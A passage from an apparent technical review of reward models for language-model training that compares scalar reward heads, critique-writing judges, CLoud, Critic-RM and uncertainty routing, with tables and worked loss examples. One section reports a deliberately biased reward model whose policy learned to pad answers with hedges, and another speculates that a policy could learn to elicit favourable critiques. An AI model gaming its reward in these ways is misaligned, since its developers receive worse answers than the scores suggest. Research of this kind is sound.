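4. The reward is the cluster's rank, so the worst cluster gets the lowest whole number and the next one gets a number one higher.

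If all the responses are in one cluster, GRPO makes no update. The method removes only differences that the reward model is unsure about or that fall within the chosen distance. With a distance of 10 points, Djokovic and Strýcová would probably share a cluster, but Farah would remain well below them.

The team tested four scalar models on the Ties part of RewardBench 2. "Separation" is the share of pairs in which a right answer clearly outscored a wrong one, and "ties" is the share of equally good pairs with nearly equal scores:

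| Scalar model | Separation, before | Separation, after | Ties, before | Ties, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 42.4 | 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 45.2 | 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 | 82.6 | 41.4 | 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 | 85.4 | 35.4 | 56.0 |

Better data fixed much of Skywork V2's bias toward elaborate style but barely changed its oversensitivity. The paper calls the loss of separation modest, which is fair for the Skywork models but not for GRM. GRM's accuracy on the benchmark, measured as the share of prompts on which every right answer outscores every wrong one, fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

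The effect on policies matters more. In one experiment, researchers deliberately trained a reward model on data where 80% of the pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores improved at first, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. A policy trained on clustered rewards hedged only a little more and kept its accuracy.

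The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction following. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the other 14 showed no clear difference. The paper says that clustering never made results worse, but three runs per setting are weak evidence for this. In one Skywork V2 setting, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one clustered run collapsed.

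Clustering helped most where training on raw scores made the policy worse. With ArmoRM and a weak penalty on changing the policy, accuracy on MATH fell from 47.2% to 19.1% after training on raw scores and to 38.0% with clustering, so in that setting it was best not to train with ArmoRM at all. Clustering made training take about 15% longer, but it still takes much less compute than having a judge write critiques.

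The study didn't test judges. Their whole-number scores often tie, which may sometimes be an advantage. RRC's ranking within the group makes oversensitivity worse because it never allows a tie.

### When compute is equal

Whether a judge's extra accuracy is worthwhile depends on how else the same compute could be used. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for competition mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter policy wrote many solutions to each problem, and either a 1.5-billion-parameter scalar model or a 32-billion-parameter judge, Heimdall, helped choose the final answer. Heimdall wrote a long critique of each solution.

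Writing 32 solutions took about 2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Scoring them all with the scalar model added 2%, while writing one critique of each added more than 150%, nearly 76 times as much. Part of that difference arose because the judge was about 21 times larger than the scalar model. With models of equal size, critiques would take closer to four times as much arithmetic as scalar scoring, although generating text one token at a time also slows the hardware down.

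The scalar model was not good enough to use alone. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, these were the results with 32 solutions per problem:

| Way of choosing the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 51.9% |
| Solution with the highest scalar score | 60.8% |
| Most common answer | 66.6% |
| Answer with the highest total scalar score | 68.8% |
| Average scalar score, minus a penalty for rare answers | 69.1% |

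Suppose three solutions end in 12, with scores of 0.3 each, and two end in 15, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. A plain vote picks 12, but a weighted vote picks 15 because its scores total 1.3, compared with 0.9 for 12. A single wrong solution with a very high score would win best-of-N, but in a weighted vote the other solutions can usually outvote it.

Montgomery and colleagues added voting to the judge as well, then compared the two systems at equal compute. Up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to write 35 solutions, the scalar model with voting was more accurate because it used nearly all of its compute to write new solutions. When they measured time instead, its lead was 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. With more compute, further solutions added little and the judge was more accurate. These results don't apply directly to tasks like writing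 a condolence letter, since voting needs short answers that a program can count.

When data and backbone are equal but compute is not, judges that reason are still more accurate than scalar models, especially on reasoning tasks and unfamiliar data. Mahan and colleagues' results and Song and colleagues' comparison of a pairwise judge with a scalar model both support this. The evidence for such an advantage is much weaker for judges that answer immediately. The only direct test with compute also equal is in mathematics, where the judge does better only with large compute budgets.

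The evidence doesn't support a general preference for either kind when training policies. Small gains in RRC, a deceptive success in the Meta experiment and a reversal in the story experiment don't establish a reliable advantage for reasoning judges. The two gold-judge experiments didn't include a scalar head, and they relied on language models to evaluate the policies. The only advantage that holds in every comparison is that the scalar model uses less compute. The saved compute can go toward more responses, a larger scorer, or a judge used on only some of the comparisons.

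## Can one model write a critique and then score it with a reward head?

In the two-headed design, a model writes a critique of one response with its language head, and its reward head then scores the prompt, response and critique together. Writing the critique takes most of the compute, so scoring a response takes about as much compute as it does with a pointwise judge. But the reward head is trained with a Bradley-Terry loss to output a continuous score, so there is no verdict to convert into a reward.

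Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, introduced this design under the name CLoud.

### The three steps of CLoud

The training prompts came from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, and Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two responses to each. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, picked the better response and wrote a critique of each one. Its instructions for a critique contained the prompt and a single response, and asked for comments without a numerical score. Training then had three steps:

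1. The backbone and language head learn to write critiques by imitating the larger model's.
2. The fine-tuned model writes its own critique of every response. These replace the larger model's critiques in the training set.
3. The developers add a new reward head and train the backbone and both heads on the updated set.

The third step uses a joint loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺, c⁺) − r(x, y⁻, c⁻)) + λ × critique loss

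Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, and c⁺ and c⁻ are the model's critiques of them. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, except that the reward head also takes the critique as input. The critique loss is the supervised fine-tuning loss on both critiques, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose the reward head gives the two blue-sky responses 1.2 and 0.4 after reading their critiques. The Bradley-Terry term is 0.37. If the critique loss averages 0.5 per token and λ is 1.25, the total is about 1.00. The paper's formula sums the loss over all tokens instead, so two 300-token critiques would give a critique loss of 300 rather than 0.5, and the preference term would be negligible. Training code usually averages, but a value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing whether the developers averaged or summed. Of the three values that Ankner and colleagues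 tried, 1.25 worked best for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

In the third step, the critique loss teaches the model little that is new, because the model wrote the critiques itself. But the loss does stop the model from forgetting how to write critiques while the Bradley-Terry term changes the backbone. The Bradley-Terry term trains the model to use a critique, but not to write more useful ones, because the critiques are fixed text by that point.

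### Why the reward head needs the model's own critiques

The second step replaces the larger model's critiques with worse ones from the smaller model because the larger model isn't available at scoring time, so the reward head will have to work with whatever the smaller model writes. Ankner and colleagues tested the alternative by training the reward head on the larger model's critiques. This lowered RewardBench scores by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters and 3.03 at 70 billion. In a best-of-16 test on Arena-Hard, it lowered scores by 3.31 and 1.56 points, respectively.

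Subtracting these losses from CLoud's gains shows how both versions compare with a scalar model trained on the same preference pairs:

| Test | Backbone | Head trained on own critiques | Head trained on larger model's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 8 billion | +4.65 | −0.95 |
| RewardBench | 70 billion | +5.84 | +2.81 |
| Best-of-16 | 8 billion | +1.84 | −1.47 |
| Best-of-16 | 70 billion | +0.89 | −0.67 |

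In three of the four cases, a model whose reward head was trained on a larger model's better critiques did worse than a model with no critiques. The head likely learns to rely on the larger model's critiques, which usually identify the decisive mistake, and then relies just as heavily on the smaller model's own critiques, which miss more. Training on the smaller model's own critiques lets the head learn how much to rely on them.

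One of the paper's examples shows why the critique deserves some distrust. The prompt asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. The answer is −2, but one response made a sign error and answered −1. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique missed the error and called −1 the only valid solution. The reward head still scored this response lower, at −0.0149 compared with 0.0027 for the correct one. That gap corresponds to a predicted preference of only 50.4% for the correct response, so the ranking may have been luck. Either way, the critique doesn't explain the score, and a person who read it to find out why the response lost would end up believing the wrong answer.

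### Why best-of-16 improved less than RewardBench

CLoud's gain on RewardBench was large enough that its 8-billion-parameter version beat the 70-billion-parameter scalar model on chat and safety prompts, though it ranked fewer than half of the harder chat pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. The gain in best-of-16 was much smaller, and there the 70-billion-parameter scalar model beat the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model.

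Part of the explanation may be that best-of-16 tested the scorers on familiar text, since Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote all the training responses as well as the 16 candidates. Mahan and colleagues found that scalar models tend to perform well on data like their training data and fall behind on other data. A critique should therefore help most on a test like RewardBench, which has responses from many models and people.

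The two tests also count mistakes differently. RewardBench penalizes every wrong ranking equally. In best-of-16, only the top choice matters, and picking the second-best response instead of the best may make almost no difference. A scorer also can't choose a response better than the best of the 16, and all 16 came from an 8-billion-parameter model whose output was compared with that of a 70-billion-parameter model.

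The judge in the best-of-16 test was Llama 3.1 405B, which had also labelled the training pairs, so the test partly measures how well each scorer learned that model's preferences. This doesn't necessarily favour CLoud, since the scalar model learned from the same labels. Ankner and colleagues didn't train a policy against CLoud. Such a policy might have gained more than these figures suggest, or it might have learned to write responses that elicit favourable critiques.

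### Averaging over critiques

The model can also write several critiques of one response and average their scores. With up to 16 critiques, accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning prompts rose by at most 0.70 points for the smaller model and 0.49 for the larger one. Averaging did not improve results in the other categories or in best-of-16. Within the reasoning prompts, accuracy improved steadily only when solutions were one or two sentences long. On longer solutions, it fell with more than eight critiques.

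Voting over critiques helped Mahan and colleagues' judges more than averaging over critiques helped the reward head. A single verdict indicates only which response won, while a vote also shows how close the comparison was. A reward head's scores can show that with one critique, so averaging over more may add less.

### Critiques from another model

A scalar model can also use critiques without learning to write them. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a separate language model write a critique of each response, appended it to the response, and trained an ordinary scalar model on the combined text. The same language model writes the critiques at scoring time, which avoids the mismatch that hurt CLoud. This requires running a second model for every response.

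The team tried six critics and three starting models, each trained on 5,000 preference pairs. With GPT-4 Turbo as the critic, the average over RewardBench's four categories rose by about 8 points for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 11 points for a 35-billion-parameter Command model. (These figures come from the paper's results table, but its text gives larger gains of 16 and 14 points.) Poor critiques could reduce accuracy. When a 7-billion-parameter chat model wrote the critiques, the Llama 2 model's accuracy on safety prompts fell from 60% to 39%.

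The benefit also depended on the scalar model's earlier training and on the amount of data. The third starting model, Command R, had already been through preference training. Critiques from five of the six critics lowered its average, and GPT-4 Turbo's made little difference. Critiques by Command R+ helped a good deal with 5,000 to 50,000 pairs, but with 200,000 pairs the model without critiques did nearly as well.

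Ye and colleagues estimate that one pair with high-quality critiques is as useful as about 40 ordinary pairs, because training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques gave better results than training on 200,000 pairs without critiques. That ratio fairly describes the saving in human labels, but GPT-4 Turbo also critiques every test response, so some of the reward head's gain may come from GPT-4 Turbo's judgment of those responses.

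To check for this, the researchers had Command R+ score responses directly, without a trained reward head. It was right on only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, far below the scalar models that used its critiques. Accuracy that far below 50% is almost certainly due to ties, which counted as wrong, so the result doesn't show how well Command R+ could distinguish better responses from worse ones.

### Critic-RM: filtering the model's own critiques

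CLoud needs a stronger model to write the first critiques, which is no help to a developer whose model is already among the strongest. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, remove this requirement with a method called Critic-RM. The model writes all its training critiques itself, and the preference labels help to weed out the bad ones:

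1. The model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, writes ten critiques of each response. Each ends in a score from 1 to 10.
2. A program keeps a preference pair only if the preferred response has the higher average score.
3. The model then improves the remaining critiques. In one version it rates each critique and keeps the best two. In the other it writes summaries of all ten, which should preserve common complaints and drop stray errors.

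The written scores serve only as a filter. The final reward comes from a reward head, as in CLoud.

Training both heads together raises a conflict over how long to train. The language head benefits from several passes over varied critiques, whereas a reward head tends to overfit after one pass through the preference pairs. Critic-RM handles this by changing the weights during training:

loss = λ(t) × critique loss + (1 − λ(t)) × Bradley-Terry loss

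During the first of two passes, λ is 1, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second, λ falls steadily from 1 to 0.1, while the weight of the Bradley-Terry loss, 1 − λ, rises from 0 to 0.9. The reward head is therefore trained for only one pass, mostly after the model can already write reasonable critiques. Constant weights and the reverse order both gave worse results.

Yu and colleagues also retrained the earlier designs with their own preference pairs and backbone, which makes this the most useful comparison of the group:

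| Model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Plain scalar model | 86.4 |
| Critiques from another model as input | 87.3 |
| CLoud | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM with summaries | 89.6 |
| Critic-RM with the best-rated critiques | 90.5 |

The paper reports Critic-RM's gain over the plain model as a relative 3.7% to 4.7%, which is 3.2 to 4.1 points. CLoud gained only 1.2 points, down from 5.84 in the original experiment with a model of the same size. The backbone probably accounts for much of the drop. Ankner and colleagues started from a base model that had only been pretrained, while Yu and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions and match preferences. This explanation is consistent with what happened with Command R.

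Most of Critic-RM's lead over the plain scalar model came from safety prompts, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Critic-RM gets different critique instructions for each kind of task, and the safety instructions explain when a response should refuse. The scalar model gets no such guidance, so the instructions may account for some of the gain.

The evidence on mathematics is better. In RewardBench's math section, most of the correct solutions are human-written and mark the final answer in one format, while GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones and used another. A scorer can therefore do well just by recognizing the format. When the researchers gave both solutions the same format, the plain model fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, while Critic-RM with summaries fell only from 83.7% to 83.0%. Critic-RM also did better on CrossEval, a benchmark of tasks that often combine several skills. Its two versions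 averaged 73.0% and 74.7%, compared with 70.1% for the plain model and 72.0% for CLoud.

### MM-RLHF: expanding what people wrote

Critiques can also start from people's explanations. In *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators spent two months ranking responses to questions about images and videos, and explained their rankings. The explanations were accurate, but they were too short to be good training material for a language head, so GPT-4o expanded them under instructions to add no claims of its own.

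The 7-billion-parameter model has the same two heads as CLoud and gives the two losses equal weight. But its reward head trains on the expanded human critiques, which is the choice that had hurt CLoud. The researchers wanted to protect the head from the poor critiques that the model writes early in training. They tested the results on 170 pairs:

| Training and scoring | Pairs ranked correctly | Prompts with every pair correct |
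|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 75% | 50% |
| With annotators' short explanations | 79% | 57% |
| With explanations expanded by GPT-4o | 85% | 67% |
| Same, with human critiques supplied at scoring | 93% | 87% |

Expanding the explanations helped more than adding the short ones did, although ten percentage points here is only 17 pairs. The last row shows how much the reward head could gain from better critiques, but it overstates what a better critic could achieve because the annotators wrote those critiques to justify the rankings the model had to predict.

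Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on the model's own critiques, so their results don't contradict CLoud's. The drop from 93% to 85% when the model writes its own critiques could partly come from the same mismatch. Averaging over several critiques made this model less accurate, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to occasional bad critiques among the samples.

### Training the critique through the preference loss

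In all these designs, the language head learns by imitation, so training doesn't reinforce critiques for leading to better scores. Feng, He and colleagues (2026) change this in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* by treating the critique as a hidden step inside the Bradley-Terry model. Preference data doesn't include critiques, so the model should average over all the critiques it might produce.

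Their model has no separate reward head. After the critique, it answers the question "Is this response good?", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. A response's strength s is the average of this probability over the critiques the model might write:

s = average over critiques of p(Yes | prompt, response, critique)

Putting these strengths into the original Bradley-Terry model gives the objective:

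loss = −log [s⁺ / (s⁺ + s⁻)]

Suppose the model writes four critiques of each blue-sky response. For response A, the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, so its strength is 0.6. For response B they are 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, so its strength is 0.3. The predicted chance that people prefer A is 0.6/0.9, or 67%, and the loss is 0.41.

The critiques are samples of text, so the model can't adjust them smoothly the way it adjusts a score. Feng and colleagues instead derive an estimate of the gradient, which contains two weights:

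- The whole update is multiplied by s⁻ / (s⁺ + s⁻), the model's probability for the wrong preference. In the example this is 0.33. For a pair that the model already ranks with confidence, it is close to zero.
- Each critique counts in proportion to its share of the "Yes" probability for its response. A's four critiques have shares of 0.38, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.04. B's have shares of 0.42, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08.

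The update favours the critiques that correctly described A as good and most strongly discourages the one that was most favourable to B. In practice, the researchers use the shares as GRPO rewards.

Critic-RM starts from a similar idea, but replaces the likelihood with a bound that splits into a Bradley-Terry loss and a critique loss. Its language head then learns to copy the filtered critiques. Here, the preference label itself shapes what the model writes, with no critiques to imitate and no stronger model. (Other methods use a separate reward for the quality of a critique.)

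The paper's ablation used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. These are accuracies on preference pairs:

| Training | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar model with untrained critiques as input | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |
| Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
| Same, without the weight for wrongly ranked pairs | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |

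Giving a scalar model critiques from an untrained critic added less than a point, and training the critic added more. The gain on mathematics is the most convincing. The 1.3-point gain on helpfulness and harmlessness could easily be chance, because the test had only 1,000 pairs. Leaving out the first weight made the method fail on two of the three tasks, apparently because training kept widening gaps that were already wide enough.

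Feng and colleagues also report large leads over pairwise judges trained with GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, their method scored 85.4% on mathematics, compared with 53.7% for a judge they trained themselves and 55.0% for RM-R1. They considered whether formatting errors explained the low scores, since their own judge hadn't first learned to imitate example critiques. But RM-R1 had, and it did little better, even after further training on the same data. They conclude that these judges fail because their training neglects preference modeling. Still, the scores are strangely low given that judges do well on reasoning elsewhere, so the comparison with the scalar model is a safer guide to what the method adds.

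The paper measures only accuracy, not whether the scores would make good rewards. In RRC, the probability of a verdict word clustered near 0 and 1 after the judge had reasoned, and the probability of "Yes" after a critique could do the same. A reward head might avoid this.

### Learning to write critiques without writing them

In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) train a reward head and a critique-writing language head on the same backbone, but use only the reward head for scoring. Their model scores image edits. Its input is a picture, an instruction such as "replace the dog with a rabbit" and the edited picture, followed by a special token. The reward head computes the score from that token's hidden state. Since the model doesn't write a critique when scoring, it needs only one forward pass, like any other scalar model.

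The loss is again a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × ranking loss + α × critique loss

The ranking loss is a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that treats each score as uncertain, and α is 0.7. GPT-5 wrote critiques for 200,000 training examples. Its input included each edit's score, so its task was to explain a known score.

Since the model never writes a critique before scoring, any gain must come from what the critiques taught the backbone. The researchers varied the training text to find out what mattered. The last column gives the improvement in an image-editing model after reinforcement learning with each reward model, on a benchmark called GEdit-Bench:

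| Text the language head learned to write | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 | Gain after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 | 0.82 |
| Neutral captions of the two images | 82.3 | 67.1 | 0.89 |
| Critiques matched with the wrong examples | 68.3 | 59.2 | 0.49 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 | not given |
| Critiques written with the score | 85.1 | 69.3 | 1.00 |

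Learning to write critiques raised accuracy by 5.9 and 4.1 points without adding computation at scoring time. About half of this gain came from captions that contain no judgment. For those examples, the model seems to learn mainly to notice what changed in the picture. Shuffled critiques seriously hurt accuracy, which rules out the explanation that any extra text helps by preventing overfitting.

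The reinforcement learning result is valuable because CLoud, Critic-RM and the method from Feng and colleagues have no such result. The final model's advantage over the plain model held on a second editing benchmark, where the final model's gain was 0.50 and the plain model's was 0.23. Three repeated runs with the final model gave similar gains, though the paper doesn't report repeats for the plain one.

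Yang and colleagues think that critiques lead the backbone to organize its hidden states around more aspects of quality. As evidence, they report that the effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the hidden states use, rose from 47 to 92. But captions alone raised it to 79, about 70% of that increase, and produced only half the gain in accuracy. Richer hidden states may therefore explain part of the accuracy gain, but not all of it.

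### Writing the critique or having learned to write it

Joint Reward Modeling shows that learning to write critiques can help by itself. Ye and colleagues' scalar models improved when given synthetic critiques, even though they had never learned to write them. CLoud and Critic-RM train a model to write critiques and also use those critiques in scoring, so their experiments can't separate the two effects. Some of CLoud's gains of 4.65 and 5.84 points may come from training the backbone to write critiques. If so, the model would keep that part of the gains even if it scored responses without first writing a critique.

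In Yu and colleagues' table, with the same preference pairs, reading another model's critiques added 0.9 points, while learning to write critiques and then reading them added 1.2. The critiques in the two cases came from different models, so the 0.3-point difference is weak evidence of how much learning to write helps. A proper test would give one jointly trained backbone two reward heads, one that scores before the critique and one that scores after it. Yang and colleagues' experiments don't include a version that writes a critique before scoring, so they show only that some gain is possible without writing one, not how much writing one would add.

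Whether the model needs to write a critique before scoring probably depends on the task. Checking a long calculation may take more steps than a single forward pass allows, and trained critiques helped Feng and colleagues' model most in mathematics. Noticing that an edit also changed the background is closer to perception, and a backbone can learn to do this from written examples and then do it immediately. If the image result carries over to text, a developer could train one backbone with both losses, score most responses immediately, and have the model write a critique only when the quick score is doubtful.

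## When should a scalar model pass a comparison to a judge?

Routing works best when the comparisons it sends to the judge are ones that the fast scorer gets wrong and the judge gets right.

### What a judge call costs

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, compared the accuracy, fees and response times of current scorers. One of them, JEV, is a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The fees are for 1,000 judgments:

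| Scorer | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Fee | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | $12.18 | 1.89 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | $6.09 | 1.74 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 76.0 | $0.51 | 0.87 s |
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | $0.04 | 0.15 s |
| Skywork V2 scalar model, 8 billion | 94.0 | 71.1 | none (run locally) | not given |

The judges received each pair in only one order, which is easier than JudgeBench's rule, so these scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The judges also didn't write critiques, and one that does would probably need more compute.

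On RewardBench, the expensive judges have no advantage over the scalar model, but on JudgeBench, GPT-6 is 22 points more accurate than the scalar model. If a training run has 100,000 prompts with eight responses each, judging every pair of responses to the same prompt takes 2.8 million comparisons, which would cost about $34,000 with GPT-6. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, similarly finds that its most reliable judges are too expensive for the millions of calls in a reinforcement learning run, at $45 to $100 for one pass through the benchmark.

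### Two reasons for doubt

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a pairwise preference model as the fast scorer because it estimates the difference between two responses' scores, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to both. This model can be unsure for two different reasons.

One reason a scalar model may predict a preference near 50% is that people disagree. If half of the annotators prefer a short condolence letter and half prefer a longer one, 50% is the correct prediction, and more training data would not change it. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A judge could still pick a winner, but its choice would mostly reflect its own preferences.

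The other reason is that the input is unfamiliar. If a model trained on everyday chat compares two proofs in number theory, its prediction is unreliable, whether it is 55% or 90%. This is epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the training data covers more kinds of input. A judge that can follow the proofs is worth calling because it adds information that the preference model lacks.

A prediction near 50% can come from either cause, so Xu and colleagues decide where to send a comparison using a separate estimate of how far it lies from the training data. They ignore how close the prediction is to 50%.

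### Measuring the distance

The estimate comes from a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). In SNGP, as *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, the uncertainty of a prediction grows with the distance between the input's hidden state and those of the training data. Xu and colleagues apply it in these steps:

1. The preference model reads the prompt and both responses, which gives a hidden state h for the last token. A constraint on the weights, called spectral normalization, keeps the model from distorting distances too much, so unfamiliar text should end up far from familiar text.
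2. Fixed random weights turn h into 4,096 features, φ. Nearby hidden states get similar features.
3. Learned weights β turn the features into a raw score difference, g = φ · β.
4. After training, the program goes through the data once more and records in a matrix, Σ, which features occurred and how often.

The uncertainty u and the final score difference p are then

u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

p = g / u

where λ is a scaling constant, set to 10. The matrix is

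Σ = [τI + sum over training pairs of σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) φᵢφᵢᵀ]⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and τ is a small constant, 0.001. Because of the inverse, φᵀΣφ is small if many training pairs had features like φ and large if few did. The factor σ(pᵢ)(1 − σ(pᵢ)) is largest, at 0.25, for training pairs to which the model assigns even odds.

Suppose a new comparison has the same features as 400 evenly matched training pairs and nothing in common with the others. The features have a length of about 1, so the sum comes to 100 in their direction, φᵀΣφ is 0.01, and u is √1.1, or 1.05. With only 40 such pairs, φᵀΣφ is 0.1 and u is √2, or 1.41. A raw difference of 1.2 shrinks to 1.14 in the first case, which gives a predicted preference of 76%, and to 0.85 in the second, which gives 70%. With a threshold of 1.40 on u, only the second comparison would go to the judge.

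*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) ranks SNGP among the strongest methods that need only one model, since it takes little more computation than an ordinary forward pass. But one model can't show whether another training run would have produced a different answer. Two preference models could both rate a comparison as familiar and still differ on which response is better.

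### From verdicts to advantages

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, either picks the better response or gives no preference, which counts as a tie. To combine these verdicts with score differences, Xu and colleagues use the inverse of the sigmoid to convert a preference probability P into a difference of log(P / (1 − P)). A win coded as 95% becomes 2.94, a loss becomes −2.94 and a tie becomes 0.

The policy trains with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a relative of GRPO. In a group of K responses,

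advantage of response i = (sum of its differences from the other responses) / (K − 1)

Suppose there are three responses. The preference model puts response 1 ahead of response 2 by 0.6, and response 2 ahead of response 3 by 0.4. It is unsure about responses 1 and 3, so that comparison goes to the judge, which prefers response 1. With a 95% coding, response 1's advantage is (0.6 + 2.94) / 2, or 1.77. Other codings of the same verdict give quite different updates:

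| Source of the difference between 1 and 3 | Difference | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of 2 | Advantage of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.70 |
| Judge's win coded as 88% | 2.00 | 1.30 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| Judge's win coded as 95% | 2.94 | 1.77 | −0.10 | −1.67 |
| Judge's win coded as 99% | 4.60 | 2.60 | −0.10 | −2.50 |

The score difference assigned to the judge's verdict therefore determines how much the verdict affects the update. Xu and colleagues argue for a high probability because the judge is strong, but in the training runs they used a difference of 2, which corresponds to 88%. A larger difference also gives the judge's mistakes more weight. Narrow and clear wins receive the same difference, whereas the preference model's differences vary.

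### How much accuracy routing recovers

Xu and colleagues trained the preference model from Llama 3.1 8B on the *HelpSteer2-Preference* pairs. Replacing the ordinary head with SNGP cost less than a point of accuracy on either benchmark. They then lowered the threshold step by step and compared the results with sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random:

| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
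|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | none | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 |
| RewardBench | all | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | none | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| RM-Bench | all | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge brought 86% of the gain from sending all of them, while sending 44.1% of the RM-Bench pairs brought 69%. The combination sometimes scored higher than either model alone. On RewardBench's chat prompts, it scored 98.3%, compared with 95.8% for the preference model and 95.5% for the judge.

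Routing uncertain pairs to the judge took 609 seconds on RewardBench and 3,007 on RM-Bench, a little over half the 1,113 and 5,642 seconds it took to judge every pair. The preference model alone took 107 and 518 seconds. Random routing made the same number of judge calls but took 541 and 2,615 seconds, which suggests that the uncertain pairs were harder and made the judge reason for longer. These times are a poor measure of total compute, because the judge ran on a remote service that accepted only 200 requests a minute.

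Random routing is a weak baseline. The size of the preference model's predicted difference also indicates doubt, without extra computation, and the paper doesn't test whether the distance estimate routes better than that. The benchmarks wouldn't settle the question, because most of their pairs have a right answer, so a close prediction usually means that the model is uncertain and rarely that people disagree. The argument for measuring distance is stronger in training, where a policy often produces several equally good responses.

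### The gain in the trained policy

The researchers next trained a Llama 3.1 8B policy on 19,456 prompts, with four responses to each. A batch of 256 prompts gives 1,536 comparisons, of which 92 to 276 went to the judge, depending on the threshold:

| Training | Comparisons judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | | 24.5 | 22.3 |
| Preference model only | 0 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
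| Uncertainty routing | 6.6% | 28.9 | 26.3 |
| Uncertainty routing | 18.3% | 29.8 | 26.5 |
| Random routing | 6.4% | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Random routing | 17.5% | 28.5 | 26.0 |

The best routed policy gained 1.7 points on Arena-Hard over the policy trained without a judge. The 95% intervals extend about two points either way, so the gain could be chance. The low score for random routing at 6.4% also suggests chance variation, since there is no obvious reason a few good verdicts would make a policy worse. Uncertainty routing beat random routing in all three settings on both benchmarks, which is better evidence than any single difference. Nobody trained a policy with the judge deciding every comparison, so the results don't show how much a judge could have added.

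### Fast and slow judgment in one model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, combine a fast and a slow mode in one backbone. The model reads a prompt and two responses, then gives its verdict, "A" or "B", either as the first token (fast mode) or after reasoning (slow mode).

Fast mode is an answer-only judge, although the paper describes it as a scalar reward model. It has no reward head and doesn't score individual responses, so its verdicts must still be converted before a policy can learn from them.

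Fast mode trains first, on 20,000 preference pairs, with the sum of two losses:

preference loss = −log σ(p(right verdict) − p(wrong verdict))

action loss = −log(p(A) + p(B))

The action loss pushes the model to put all its probability on the two verdicts, "A" and "B". Suppose A is the better response and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.7, "B" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1. The preference loss is −log σ(0.5), or 0.47, and the action loss is −log 0.9, or 0.11. The preference loss resembles Bradley-Terry, but it compares probabilities, which can differ by at most 1, so it can't fall below 0.31.

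The second stage trains slow mode with GRPO. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt makes the model reason, and the reward depends on whether the verdict is right and properly formatted. This stage changed fast mode's accuracy by less than a point. The 8-billion-parameter model's slow-mode accuracy on RM-Bench was 88.2% with the first stage and 83.4% without it.

When the model is in use, two tests decide whether the fast verdict stands:

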